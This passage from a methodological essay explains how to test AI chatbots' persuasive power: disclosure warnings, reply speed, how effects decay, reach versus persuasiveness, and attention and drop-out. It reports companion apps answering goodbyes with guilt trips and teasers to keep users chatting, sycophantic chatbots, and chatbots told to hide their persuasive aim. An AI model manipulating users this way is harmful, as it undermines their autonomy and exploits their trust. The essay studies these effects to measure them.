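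Testers should therefore not use the published average to predict the effect of changing a chatbot's interface. In the book experiments, the measured effects of placement were 2.4 and 6.8 points, which both sides of the dispute would consider possible.

### What people learn just before the conversation

Since 2 August 2026, a European Union rule has required chatbot providers to tell people they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 1,500 UK adults each talk to the same version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies. They instructed the chatbot to use facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal.

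A third of the participants saw no notice, and their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points. Another third saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and their support rose by 13.1 points. The rest saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, but many did not know that it was trying to change their minds. The card disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

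Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, suggest that a general warning can protect people without telling them which side the AI will take. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, which have not yet been peer reviewed, some participants read a short paragraph before talking to the AI. It explained that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take made no clear difference.

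The 48% figure may be too low. The chatbot nearly always argued against a person's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody argues with them. Some of the change in the unwarned group therefore probably wasn't persuasion, and a warning probably wouldn't remove that part. The reductions look smaller in points, at 1.8 in the first experiment and about 3.2 in the second, where the interval for the general warning just included zero.

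Warnings helped the book buyers much less. The warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The published standard errors give an interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. Even a 12.5-point reduction would have removed less than a third of the chatbot's effect above chance. This comparison is slightly weaker than the others because the groups with warnings or hidden steering took part about two weeks after the rest.

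The contrast may arise because someone who distrusts a political argument can keep their old opinion, while someone choosing an unfamiliar book has no earlier opinion to keep and depends on the same chatbot for information about the alternatives. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is a reason not to assume that a warning halves every effect.

Small signs of effort can also matter. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to judge a fictional flood-defence budget that experts had recommended. A chatbot then gave everyone the same arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For some participants, it said it would tailor its explanations to their job, studies or hobbies, and it used analogies from those fields. For some it was also warm, with praise and emojis.

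Tailoring made the neutral chatbot less persuasive, reducing the loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points. Adding warmth instead of tailoring had the same effect. A chatbot with both features was about as persuasive as one with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring and praise may have revealed an intent to persuade, which would fit the results for warnings.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on disclosure. With about 100 people in each group, the interval for the effect of tailoring runs from roughly 0.6 to 13.6 points, and a study that small tends to detect an effect only when chance has exaggerated it. The decisions also showed a different pattern from the confidence ratings. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with no clear difference between the four chatbots.

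Personal information sometimes backfires, but it helped slightly in the 19-model study, where the model could use it without telling people.

### Consent forms as part of the treatment

These experiments imply that everything a participant reads before the first message is part of the treatment. The same chatbot would score about 13 points under one information sheet and 6 under another on the policies that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested. That difference is larger than many differences between models. If the consent form says "In this study, an AI will try to change your mind", the study measures the effect on people who have been warned.

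That may be the right quantity to measure if the deployed system will carry the same warning. If the system will hide its purpose, the test will probably underestimate the harm. Doubling the result is not a safe correction, as the example of the book buyers shows.

Ethics committees may object to hiding a study's purpose. A common compromise is to tell participants beforehand that the study involves a conversation with an AI, then explain the aim in a debrief. Salvi and colleagues did this with people who had already agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Such people may be more suspicious than most, so the sample may not be typical. Testers should publish the full consent form and instructions with the result.

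### Fixing, randomising or varying

A tester can keep each element of order and wording the same for everyone, randomise it, or deliberately compare versions of it.

Keeping part of the presentation constant in a test makes sense when the real product will also keep it constant. If a shopping assistant always shows five items with sponsored ones first, the test should too, though the result will then apply only to that arrangement.

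Randomising suits choices with no obvious right option, such as which issue comes first or which of ten equally good phrasings of a policy a person reads. It stops one arbitrary choice from determining the whole result, although order and wording still have an influence. It takes almost no extra effort, since the software can do it without any extra participants.

Deliberately comparing versions of an element is worthwhile when the element might change the conclusion and real systems will differ in it. Disclosure of intent is currently the clearest example. Each version needs enough people to estimate the difference between versions precisely, so few studies can compare more than two or three elements this way.

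Suppose 2,000 people take part in a test with two issues, net zero and housing. Half of them discuss both with a persuasive chatbot, and half have harmless chats instead. In each group, the software randomly puts net zero first for half the people and second for the rest. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the results for net zero might look like this:

| Position of net zero | Persuasive effect (pp) | 95% interval |
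|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0 | 5.9 to 12.1 |
| Second | 5.0 | 1.9 to 8.1 |
| Both orders together | 7.0 | 4.8 to 9.2 |

The 9.0 pp effect is the one to compare with studies in which each person discusses a single issue, because it comes from people who discussed net zero first. The difference between the two orders is 4.0 pp, with an interval from −0.4 to 8.4, so the test is too small to show that order matters. But readers who see the results for both halves know that order might matter, and that the effect in second place could be well under half of 9.0 pp. They couldn't have learned this from the report if the tester had put net zero first for everyone, because it would have contained only the 9.0 pp figure.

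## Deciding when to persuade and when to measure

After choosing what people will see, a tester must decide how fast the chatbot replies, how long before a real decision to hold the conversation, and how long after the conversation to ask the final questions. In most AI persuasion experiments, the chatbot replies almost at once, nobody faces a real decision, and the final questions follow within minutes. The effect can be much smaller at another reply speed or a few months later.

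### The speed of the conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In the first three, participants exchanged messages about one of ten UK policies with either a person or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

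| Persuader | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance.

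Making the AI's replies shorter and slower did more to close the gap. They normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words and taken 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a restricted version that averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds. Its effect was 4.2 pp smaller than the unrestricted AI's and about the same as the coached debaters' (the interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 1.6).

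Because the restriction changed speed and length together, we can't tell how much either matters alone. The researchers think the AI normally wins by fitting in more information. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and participants' ratings of its arguments fell more than their ratings of how well it understood them. But the number of claims can't be the only factor, because the restricted AI made more than twice as many as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6.

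Waiting may also have mattered. The restricted AI took 92 seconds per reply, so people spent about ten minutes of an average conversation waiting, which gave them time to think of objections or look at something else. A tester could separate the effects of delay and reply length by adding one group that gets long replies slowly and another that gets short replies immediately.

Until someone does that, a test should use the pace of the real product. A chatbot on a company's website will probably answer immediately. One that poses as a person in a messaging app may need to write slowly to be believable, and participants did rate the restricted AI as more human. Testing the messaging chatbot at full speed could overstate its effect by about 4 percentage points.

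### How quickly an effect fades

In September 2026, the researchers contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies they had discussed. Their conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp) | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
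| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Both effects in each row come from the same conversations. If the immediate effect had included everyone and the later effect only those who came back, the change between them could have reflected differences between people who return to a survey and people who don't, as well as fading.

Persuasion researchers call this shrinking decay. If an effect decays at a constant rate, the share that remains after $t$ months is

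$$\text{share remaining} = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the half-life, the time it takes to lose half the effect. For the AI, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The share remaining at follow-up was 1.9/12.9, or about 15%.
2. Taking ten months as the delay for everyone, the half-life is $10 \times \ln 2 / \ln(12.9/1.9)$, or about 3.6 months.
3. After one month, $2^{-1/3.6}$, or 83%, should remain. That would be 10.7 pp.

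Experiments that did contact people after a month found much less. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, puts the share at roughly a third for the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. (David Rand, a senior author of both studies, put the British share at around half in comments that the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard published, but the preprint gives the lower figures.)

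Sampling error in the later estimate can't explain the gap. Even if the true effect at follow-up was only 0.4 pp, the bottom of its interval, and everyone had answered after five months, a constant rate of decay would still leave 50% of the effect after one month. Projecting the one-month figures forwards doesn't fit the later estimate either. An effect that kept only 42% of its size each month would have less than 0.02% left after ten months, far too little to detect.

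So either decay is fast at first and then slow, or the studies differ in some way that affects the decay they measured. If 39% of an effect remains after one month and 15% after ten, the half-life is about three weeks during the first month and more than six months after that. Earlier research on newspaper opinion pieces found a similar pattern. The effect of those pieces roughly halved in ten days and then held steady for up to a month, according to the summary in *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025).

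The studies also used different models and policies. In the expert experiments, people had about four conversations each, which may have affected how much they remembered. If participants in the 19-model study were debriefed the same day, some may have discounted what the chatbot had told them. Only an experiment that contacts the same people at both one month and ten months can settle the question.

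A few small studies found no decay. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss immoral acts with a chatbot that tried to change how harshly they judged those acts. They report that the effect grew over the next two weeks, but the growth disappears when we subtract the change in the control scenarios, which people had discussed with a neutral chatbot. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings on a nine-point scale were 0.50 points lower immediately afterwards and 0.67 lower two weeks later, while control ratings were 0.03 and 0.20 lower. Subtracting the control change leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times. An effect that lasts two weeks is still notable, but the sample was tiny.

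*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the estimated effect was practically the same after 14 days. However, the interval for the change includes a loss of about half the original effect, so the effect may have decayed substantially without being detected. Willingness to doubt oneself may also last longer than a view on one policy, which new events can quickly contradict.

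OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a test of voice conversations about party preferences with more than 3,800 people. A week later, the effect was only 0.8%.

The share of an effect that remains is a ratio of two noisy estimates, so a single value can be far off. In one experiment by Baum and colleagues, people read articles about breaking up big technology companies, written in the style of the television channels MSNBC or Fox News. A week later, the estimated effect of the MSNBC articles was 141% of its original size, while that of the Fox articles was close to zero. Only 38% of participants returned, and noise is a more likely explanation than a real difference of that size.

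### The sleeper effect

Some psychologists have claimed that persuasion can grow with time. In research for the US Army during the Second World War, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported that a film shown to soldiers had a larger effect on some of their opinions after several weeks than after several days. The usual explanation for this "sleeper effect" is that people discount a message because they distrust its source, then forget the source but remember the argument.

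The effect has replicated poorly. Baum and colleagues cite four later works, published between 1973 and 2022, that failed to find it except in limited circumstances. A tester therefore has little reason to expect that a chatbot with no persuasive effect today will have one next month.

A weaker form of the same process could still matter for warnings about AI. Suppose a chatbot moves unwarned people by 10 pp and warned people by 5 pp, and a month later the effect is 4 pp in both groups. The effect hasn't grown in either group, so this isn't a sleeper effect in the strict sense, but the warning no longer protects anyone. Researchers who test a warning should therefore follow up with both groups.

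### The distance from the decision

Decay matters much less when people act during the conversation or straight after it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants got another £1 and the same choice. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on this second donation, but the charity had already received the money from the first. Anyone worried about a chatbot that talks people into a single payment should therefore look at the immediate effect. The later effect matters more when the goal is to create regular donors.

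In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an analysis of 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day often seemed to work when researchers measured the effect immediately, but it had faded by the time people voted.

Television advertising shows a similar pattern. A real campaign in Texas let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomise when and where its advertisements ran. Their 2011 paper reported that the advertisements had a strong but short-lived effect on voting preferences.

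Waiting until the last minute doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people may be harder to persuade by then. They know more about the candidates, and rival campaigns are competing for their attention. What counts is

$$\text{effect at the decision} = \text{immediate effect} \times \text{share that survives}$$

Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 percentage points (pp) six months before a vote, and 20% of that effect lasts until voting day. A week before the vote, it moves them by 3 pp, but 80% of the effect lasts. On voting day, the early conversation still has an effect of 2.0 pp and the late one 2.4 pp. A tester who measured the effects right after each conversation would conclude that the early one was more than three times as powerful.

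The campaign experiments mostly tested brief contact such as leaflets, phone calls and advertisements, so they don't prove that a ten-minute conversation with an AI would also have no effect on votes. They are still a strong reason not to treat a change in stated preference months before an election as a forecast of votes.

### Repeated conversations

A company or campaign can make up for decay by persuading the same people again, but it is hard to establish whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. In Baum and colleagues' main experiment on this question, 1,194 Americans each read one article a week for two consecutive weeks. Each article was randomly a Fox News piece against legalising marijuana, an MSNBC piece in favour, or a piece about grocery shopping. This produced nine combinations, each with at most 148 people. The 95% interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.62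 to 5.92 times the effect of one, too wide to tell whether the second article increased the effect, left it unchanged or reversed it.

The researchers then calculated that the original design would need 33,083 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one article and two, even if the second Fox article worked as well as the first. A simpler version with three combinations would need 11,028. Both numbers would be higher if the second article added less than the first, which the researchers think is more plausible. They cite one earlier study in which a second exposure added a smaller effect and another in which repetition added none.

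The required numbers are so large because reading one article has a small effect. For two equal groups, the total number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ is about

$$N = \frac{31.4\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final scores. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people. An AI conversation has a much larger effect than an article, so an experiment on repeated conversations may be quite feasible. Suppose one group has two persuasive conversations and the other has a neutral chat followed by a persuasive one. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an extra 4.5 pp in the first group takes about 970 people. Detecting an extra 1 pp takes about 19,600.

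Calculating the effect of repetition from single conversations, instead of testing it, is risky. If every monthly conversation added 9 pp and 39% of the accumulated effect survived to the next one, the effect just after each conversation would level off at $9/(1-0.39)$, or about 15 pp. With weekly conversations and the same rate of decay, it would level off at about 46 pp. The assumption that each conversation adds 9 pp must fail at some point, because many people start too close to the end of the scale to move 46 pp, and later conversations would probably repeat earlier arguments.

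The best-known study of repeated AI conversations can't show where that point is. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 770 Italians who each had four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they held their initial position and how much the conversation had changed their views. For most, the strength of their initial position changed little, but they reported more change when asked about it directly. People who trusted AI more also tended to report more change.

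The study's design cannot fully support the claim in its title. It had no comparison group that went without the conversations, and people's own reports of how much they have changed are a poor measure of actual change. The software also prompted participants to challenge the AI early on, with ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which may have helped them to resist. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations, and those who did may have been unusually patient or fond of chatbots.

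### The moment someone says goodbye

Repeated contact also gives an AI opportunities that a single test never includes, such as when a user says goodbye. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 that several popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, often answered farewells with emotional appeals. A chatbot might make the user feel guilty for leaving, hint at something it was about to reveal, or ignore the goodbye and keep talking.

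In experiments with US adults, these replies kept people chatting longer after they said goodbye than a neutral farewell did. Curiosity and anger seemed to explain this better than enjoyment, since some people stayed to object. Some of the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measured only the next few minutes would count such a tactic as a success, even though it might lose customers within a month.

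An ordinary persuasion test ends when the participant leaves, so it can't detect emotional appeals that a chatbot makes when someone says goodbye. A tester can study these by letting people end the conversation whenever they like and randomly assigning the chatbot to reply with either a neutral farewell or an emotional appeal. The tester can then compare how much longer people stay and whether they come back the following week. These experiments measured continued use rather than changes in opinion, so they don't show that goodbye is also a good time to change someone's political views.

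### When to measure

A reasonable schedule is to measure the effect immediately, after one month and, where people face a real decision, when they make it. The immediate result allows comparison with other studies. The one-month result shows how much of the effect remains after the initial steep drop, if effects decay that way, and several AI studies have already used the same interval.

Studies need more participants for each later measurement because the effect shrinks and some people drop out. The table applies the formula above to a chatbot with an immediate effect of 9 percentage points. It assumes that the effect decays in the fast-then-slow pattern, that scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that 60% of people return.

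| When | Expected effect (pp) | Answers needed | People to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9.0 | 240 | 240 |
| After one month | 3.5 | 1,600 | 2,700 |
| At a vote ten months later | 1.3 | 11,600 | 19,300 |

Adjusting for people's first answers would reduce all these numbers. A 60% return rate is realistic, though not guaranteed. About 69% of the participants in the first three expert experiments answered again. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and sustainable shopping, only half of the people recruited (287 of 576) were left after about two months. By then, only the group that had talked to an animated beluga whale still made clearly greener choices than the control group. The other avatars may have had lasting effects that were too small to detect with so few people left.

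The control group also has to answer at every stage, because events such as a fuel crisis can change everyone's opinion between measurements.

Testers also need to decide when to debrief participants. OpenAI waited until people had completed the one-week follow-up, then played them audio clips that supported the other side. An early debrief can weaken the effect the follow-up is meant to measure, but a late one leaves people with possibly false information for longer. A month's delay may be acceptable for a claim about bus fares but not for one about medicines. Testers should report when they debriefed participants, because a small effect at one month could be due to the debrief as much as to forgetting.

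Records are a better measure of the decision itself than people's memory of it. In the United States, public files show who voted but not for whom, so the tester still has to ask people, soon after polling day, which candidate they chose. For purchases, the company's data can show whether people kept or returned the product. If no particular decision follows, as with a general opinion about carbon emissions, a ten-month follow-up is rarely worth the 19,300 recruits it needs, and most testers can stop after one month.

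## Accounting for attention and for who would take part

In almost all the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot. Outside an experiment, most people can ignore a chatbot's message, and those who answer can leave after a single line. A chatbot that shifts paid participants' opinions by 10 percentage points may therefore shift average opinion among all the people it contacts by less than 1 percentage point.

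### Offering a conversation and having one

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and invites them to discuss a housing policy with its chatbot. If 5% reply, and the conversation moves those 5,000 people by 10 pp on average, the average effect on everyone the campaign texted is

$$0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 0 = 0.5 \text{ pp}$$

Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference the offer makes to everyone who gets it, whether or not they take it up. The campaign needs that number to decide whether the texts are worth sending. The 10 pp is the effect on people who have a conversation, which matters more to someone who wants to know what the chatbot does to its users.

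A tester can randomly choose who gets a political text and later survey everyone, including people who never replied. The average difference between people who were sent the text and people who weren't is the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the share who replied gives the effect on repliers. If the intention-to-treat effect is 0.5 pp and 5% replied, the effect on repliers is 0.5/0.05 = 10 pp. Comparing repliers with non-repliers wouldn't work, because people who answer political texts probably had different opinions to begin with.

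That division assumes that the text has no effect on people who don't reply, but it may annoy them. If it lowers their support by 0.2 pp, the average effect on everyone falls to 0.31 pp. Dividing that by the 5% who reply gives an estimate of 6.2 pp, though the conversation's actual effect is 10 pp.

People may be annoyed when a campaign uses AI to contact them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge a description of a campaign's approach to voters. The description randomly varied whether the campaigner was a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. People found the AI version less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and they thought worse of the organisation behind it. There was no clear drop in willingness to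 take part, so using AI may damage a campaign's reputation without reducing the number of people who reply. But participants were only judging a description, and they may respond differently to a real invitation.

Diluted effects are also hard to detect. Under the sample-size formula used for repeated conversations, with the same standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 200 people to detect an effect of 10 pp and about 78,500 to detect one of 0.5 pp. All 78,500 have to answer the survey.

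### Why reach usually matters more than persuasiveness

The total number of people whose minds a message changes depends on two things:

$$\text{people persuaded} = \text{people reached} \times \text{effect per person}$$

A post that reaches 10,000 people and raises support for a policy by 2 percentage points persuades 200 of them. If the post were three times as persuasive, it would persuade 600. If it kept its 2-point effect but reached a million people, it would persuade 20,000.

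*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that, in practice, ordinary content with a huge audience usually has more total influence than highly persuasive content with an ordinary audience. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

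The same arithmetic applies to the choice between a chatbot and a static message. GPT-4o's conversations in the 19-model study were about one and a half times as persuasive as its short texts, so they persuade more people in total only if they reach more than about two thirds as many. It's much easier to show someone a paragraph than to get them to chat for nine minutes.

Reach matters less in some cases. If a company is choosing between two versions of a chatbot for the same product, both will have the same users, so only the effect per person can differ. A large effect can also be serious even when it reaches few people, as when a chatbot persuades fifty pensioners to hand over their savings.

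A wide audience may also be inattentive. A hundredfold advantage in reach disappears if the wider audience is so inattentive that the message has only 1% of its usual effect on them. The best-known comparison of the costs of AI and conventional campaigning depends most on its assumption about how much effect a message has on inattentive people.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

That comparison comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They start from the political scientist John Zaller's idea that a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Most AI experiments measure only acceptance, because researchers guarantee that participants receive the message.

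Chen and colleagues first compared acceptance. In one experiment with 5,198 Americans, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three policies, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

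The researchers then estimated what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's social networks that invited people to a conversation, some offering $1 and others offering no payment. They also calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific and, for comparison, estimated the cost of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded person |
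|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the third column, which reflects Chen and colleagues' assumption that a conversation keeps its full effect outside the experiment while an advertisement keeps 1%. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect would remain outside the experiment, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, partly because campaigns often have minimal effects in the field and experts tend to be overconfident.

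With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded person instead of $100. It becomes cheaper than every chatbot option if it keeps more than about 2% of its effect. If conversations lose half their effect outside the experiment, the chatbot's cost doubles to between $96 and $147. A loss that large is plausible because, in the transcripts, people on Prolific engaged with the chatbot more than people who came from Meta.

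Other errors could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The 5 pp effect came from a three-minute video, and a 30-second advertisement may have a smaller lasting effect. Newer models may also be more persuasive than the two that Chen and colleagues tested. Anyone can redo the comparison with better numbers, and the most useful improvement would be a better estimate of the share of each effect that survives outside the experiment.

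The evidence on how many people will talk to a chatbot is firmer because it comes from real behaviour. The Meta advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people. Of these, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two, so more than a quarter of those who started stopped after one message. If one-message conversations have no effect, this method's cost per persuaded person rises from $53 to about $73.

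Fewer than 1% of those who saw the advertisement had a conversation of two messages or more. An effect of 5 pp on each of these people averages out to 0.04 pp across everyone who saw the advertisement, slightly less than the 0.05 pp assumed for the YouTube advertisement.

Scaling up is harder still. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 people, and that having a chatbot talk to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active US users would persuade 5,500. They conclude that chatbots do not currently pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change.

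### Companies that already have an audience

These costs apply to campaigns that have to buy attention, which the companies behind popular chatbots already have. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A shift of 0.1 percentage points among that many people would equal 121,000 changed minds, twice the projected total from the Meta advertisement.

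Such a shift needn't be deliberate. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The chatbot had no instructions to persuade anyone, and in one group it had no instructions about which side to support either. People in that group still moved towards "not far enough" by 0.37 points on a 0–10 scale (3.7 pp), compared with people who only recorded their own views.

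When instructed to maintain a position, the chatbot moved people 0.96 points towards "not far enough" but only 0.38 points towards "too far". Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model argues better for positions it already leans towards, although good arguments for the other side may be scarcer. The study tested one topic and used a model that OpenAI has since retired, so the size of the effect is no guide to current chatbots.

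The experiment also suggests why reach and persuasiveness need separate measurements. The researchers used another AI model to judge which conversations were sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot flattered people or avoided challenging them. People felt better after those conversations and found them more persuasive, by 1.7 points out of 10, but sycophancy had no clear link with how far their opinions moved. A flattering chatbot might gain influence if people enjoy it and come back more often, but the experiment couldn't measure this because it used a single compulsory conversation.

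### What real campaigns show so far

In the autumn of 2026, a growing number of American campaigns were using chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one though he was personally against AI. The chatbots worked from campaign-approved material and could hold thousands of conversations a day. They recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds.

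The CBS News article appeared on 30 October, four days before the midterm elections, so results from any trial of these texts' effect on votes could only come later. Until they do, the number of conversations shows that campaigns have adopted the technology but not that it works. Case studies from companies that sell texting software have the same limitation. A high reply rate is useful evidence about reach, but showing that the texts won votes requires a comparison with similar voters who didn't get them.

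Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, expects the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit the effect of persuasive AI for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad. He accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments and that they make persuasion cheap, at least in theory, but he thinks attention is the harder problem. Consistent with his view, OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its models, and that the models did not seem to have won them a meaningfully larger audience.

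Łukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, interprets the same kind of experiments very differently. He expects language models to reshape both political campaigns and online propaganda, with operations built around long conversations with consistent fake personalities. If he is right, operators may not need to buy advertisements to get attention, because people will talk to a chatbot they mistake for an acquaintance. The Meta figures are weak evidence about that case, since the people who saw those advertisements knew they were being invited to talk to a chatbot.

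Chatbots have had no visible effect on elections so far, which is evidence against very large effects. If they had moved whole electorates by 10 percentage points, pollsters would have noticed. But an effect of 0.5 percentage points would go unnoticed among everything else that happens in an election, and could still decide a close one.

A campaign could measure the effect of its own texts by not sending them to a random part of its list. Turnout is the easiest outcome to check, because the campaign can use public voting records instead of a survey. Even so, if about half the people on the list vote, detecting a rise of 0.5 percentage points takes about 314,000 people, split equally between those who get the texts and those who don't. A small campaign for Congress may not have enough names, but several campaigns that use the same software could pool their lists.

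### Attention checks

Inattention is also a problem in experiments, where people may click through without reading, so many studies include an attention check. In the voice experiment, for example, one question told people to select "Strongly agree".

Removing people who fail an attention check before random assignment doesn't bias the comparison, because it affects all the groups equally. But the study then estimates the effect only on people who pass. Suppose a chatbot moves attentive people by 10 pp and inattentive people by 2 pp, and a fifth of participants are inattentive. The average effect is 8.4 pp with everyone included and 10 pp with the inattentive people removed.

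Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances reported in 2014 that passing attention checks is related to politically relevant characteristics, so removing people who fail can also make a sample less representative. They recommended using several checks and reporting results at different levels of attention. In a persuasion test, reporting results this way also shows how quickly the effect falls as attention falls.

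Removing people because of what they do after assignment is much riskier. Suppose 70% of participants are interested in politics and 30% are bored by it. Without the chatbot, the interested would score 60 and the bored 40. The chatbot moves the interested by 10 pp and the bored not at all. The tester then asks the chatbot group what the conversation was about and removes everyone who can't answer, which is all the bored people.

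| | Control group | Chatbot group | Estimated effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone included | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| Bored people removed from the chatbot group | 54 | 70 | 16 |

The second estimate is larger than the effect on anyone in the experiment, because the tester compares interested people with a mix of interested and bored people. Giving the control group a similar question about its own conversation would help only if the same kinds of people failed it, but a chat about dogs may bore different people than a chat about taxes.

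The safest approach is to run every check before assignment, then analyse everyone in the group the software assigned them to, however little attention they paid. Testers can also report the effect on people who listened, using attention measured beforehand.

### A voice experiment that lost 29% of its participants

People who drop out of an experiment can bias it in the same way as people the researchers exclude. In the voice experiment, 870 people passed the first attention check, but the final analysis included only 616 of them, a loss of 29.2%. The 19-model study, which used typed conversations, lost a few per cent.

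Most of the 254 missing people dropped out by choice, 168 of them before giving a final opinion. Others had technical trouble, such as a chatbot that never connected. The researchers also asked ten people to withdraw because they had engaged too little, including four who had said only a sentence or two. In everyday use, someone who says one sentence and stops is a normal user, and the chatbot probably has little effect on them.

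Frantzi and colleagues think the loss of participants was mostly technical and largely random. Their best evidence is that 107 of the missing people never opened the voice application and another 92 opened it but had no conversation, so the chatbot's arguments can't have made them leave.

Their statistical evidence is less reassuring. A test for differences in drop-out rates between the four groups gave a p-value of 0.064, so differences at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time if the true rates were equal. This is just above the conventional 5% limit, and the researchers took it as no evidence of a difference. I read it as a reason to check how much the missing people could affect the results.

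Take the 0.96-point effect in the group whose chatbot argued that feminism has not gone far enough, and suppose that this group and the control group each lost 29.2%:

1. **The missing people would not have moved.** The effect among everyone who passed the first check is then 0.96 × 0.708, or about 0.68 points.
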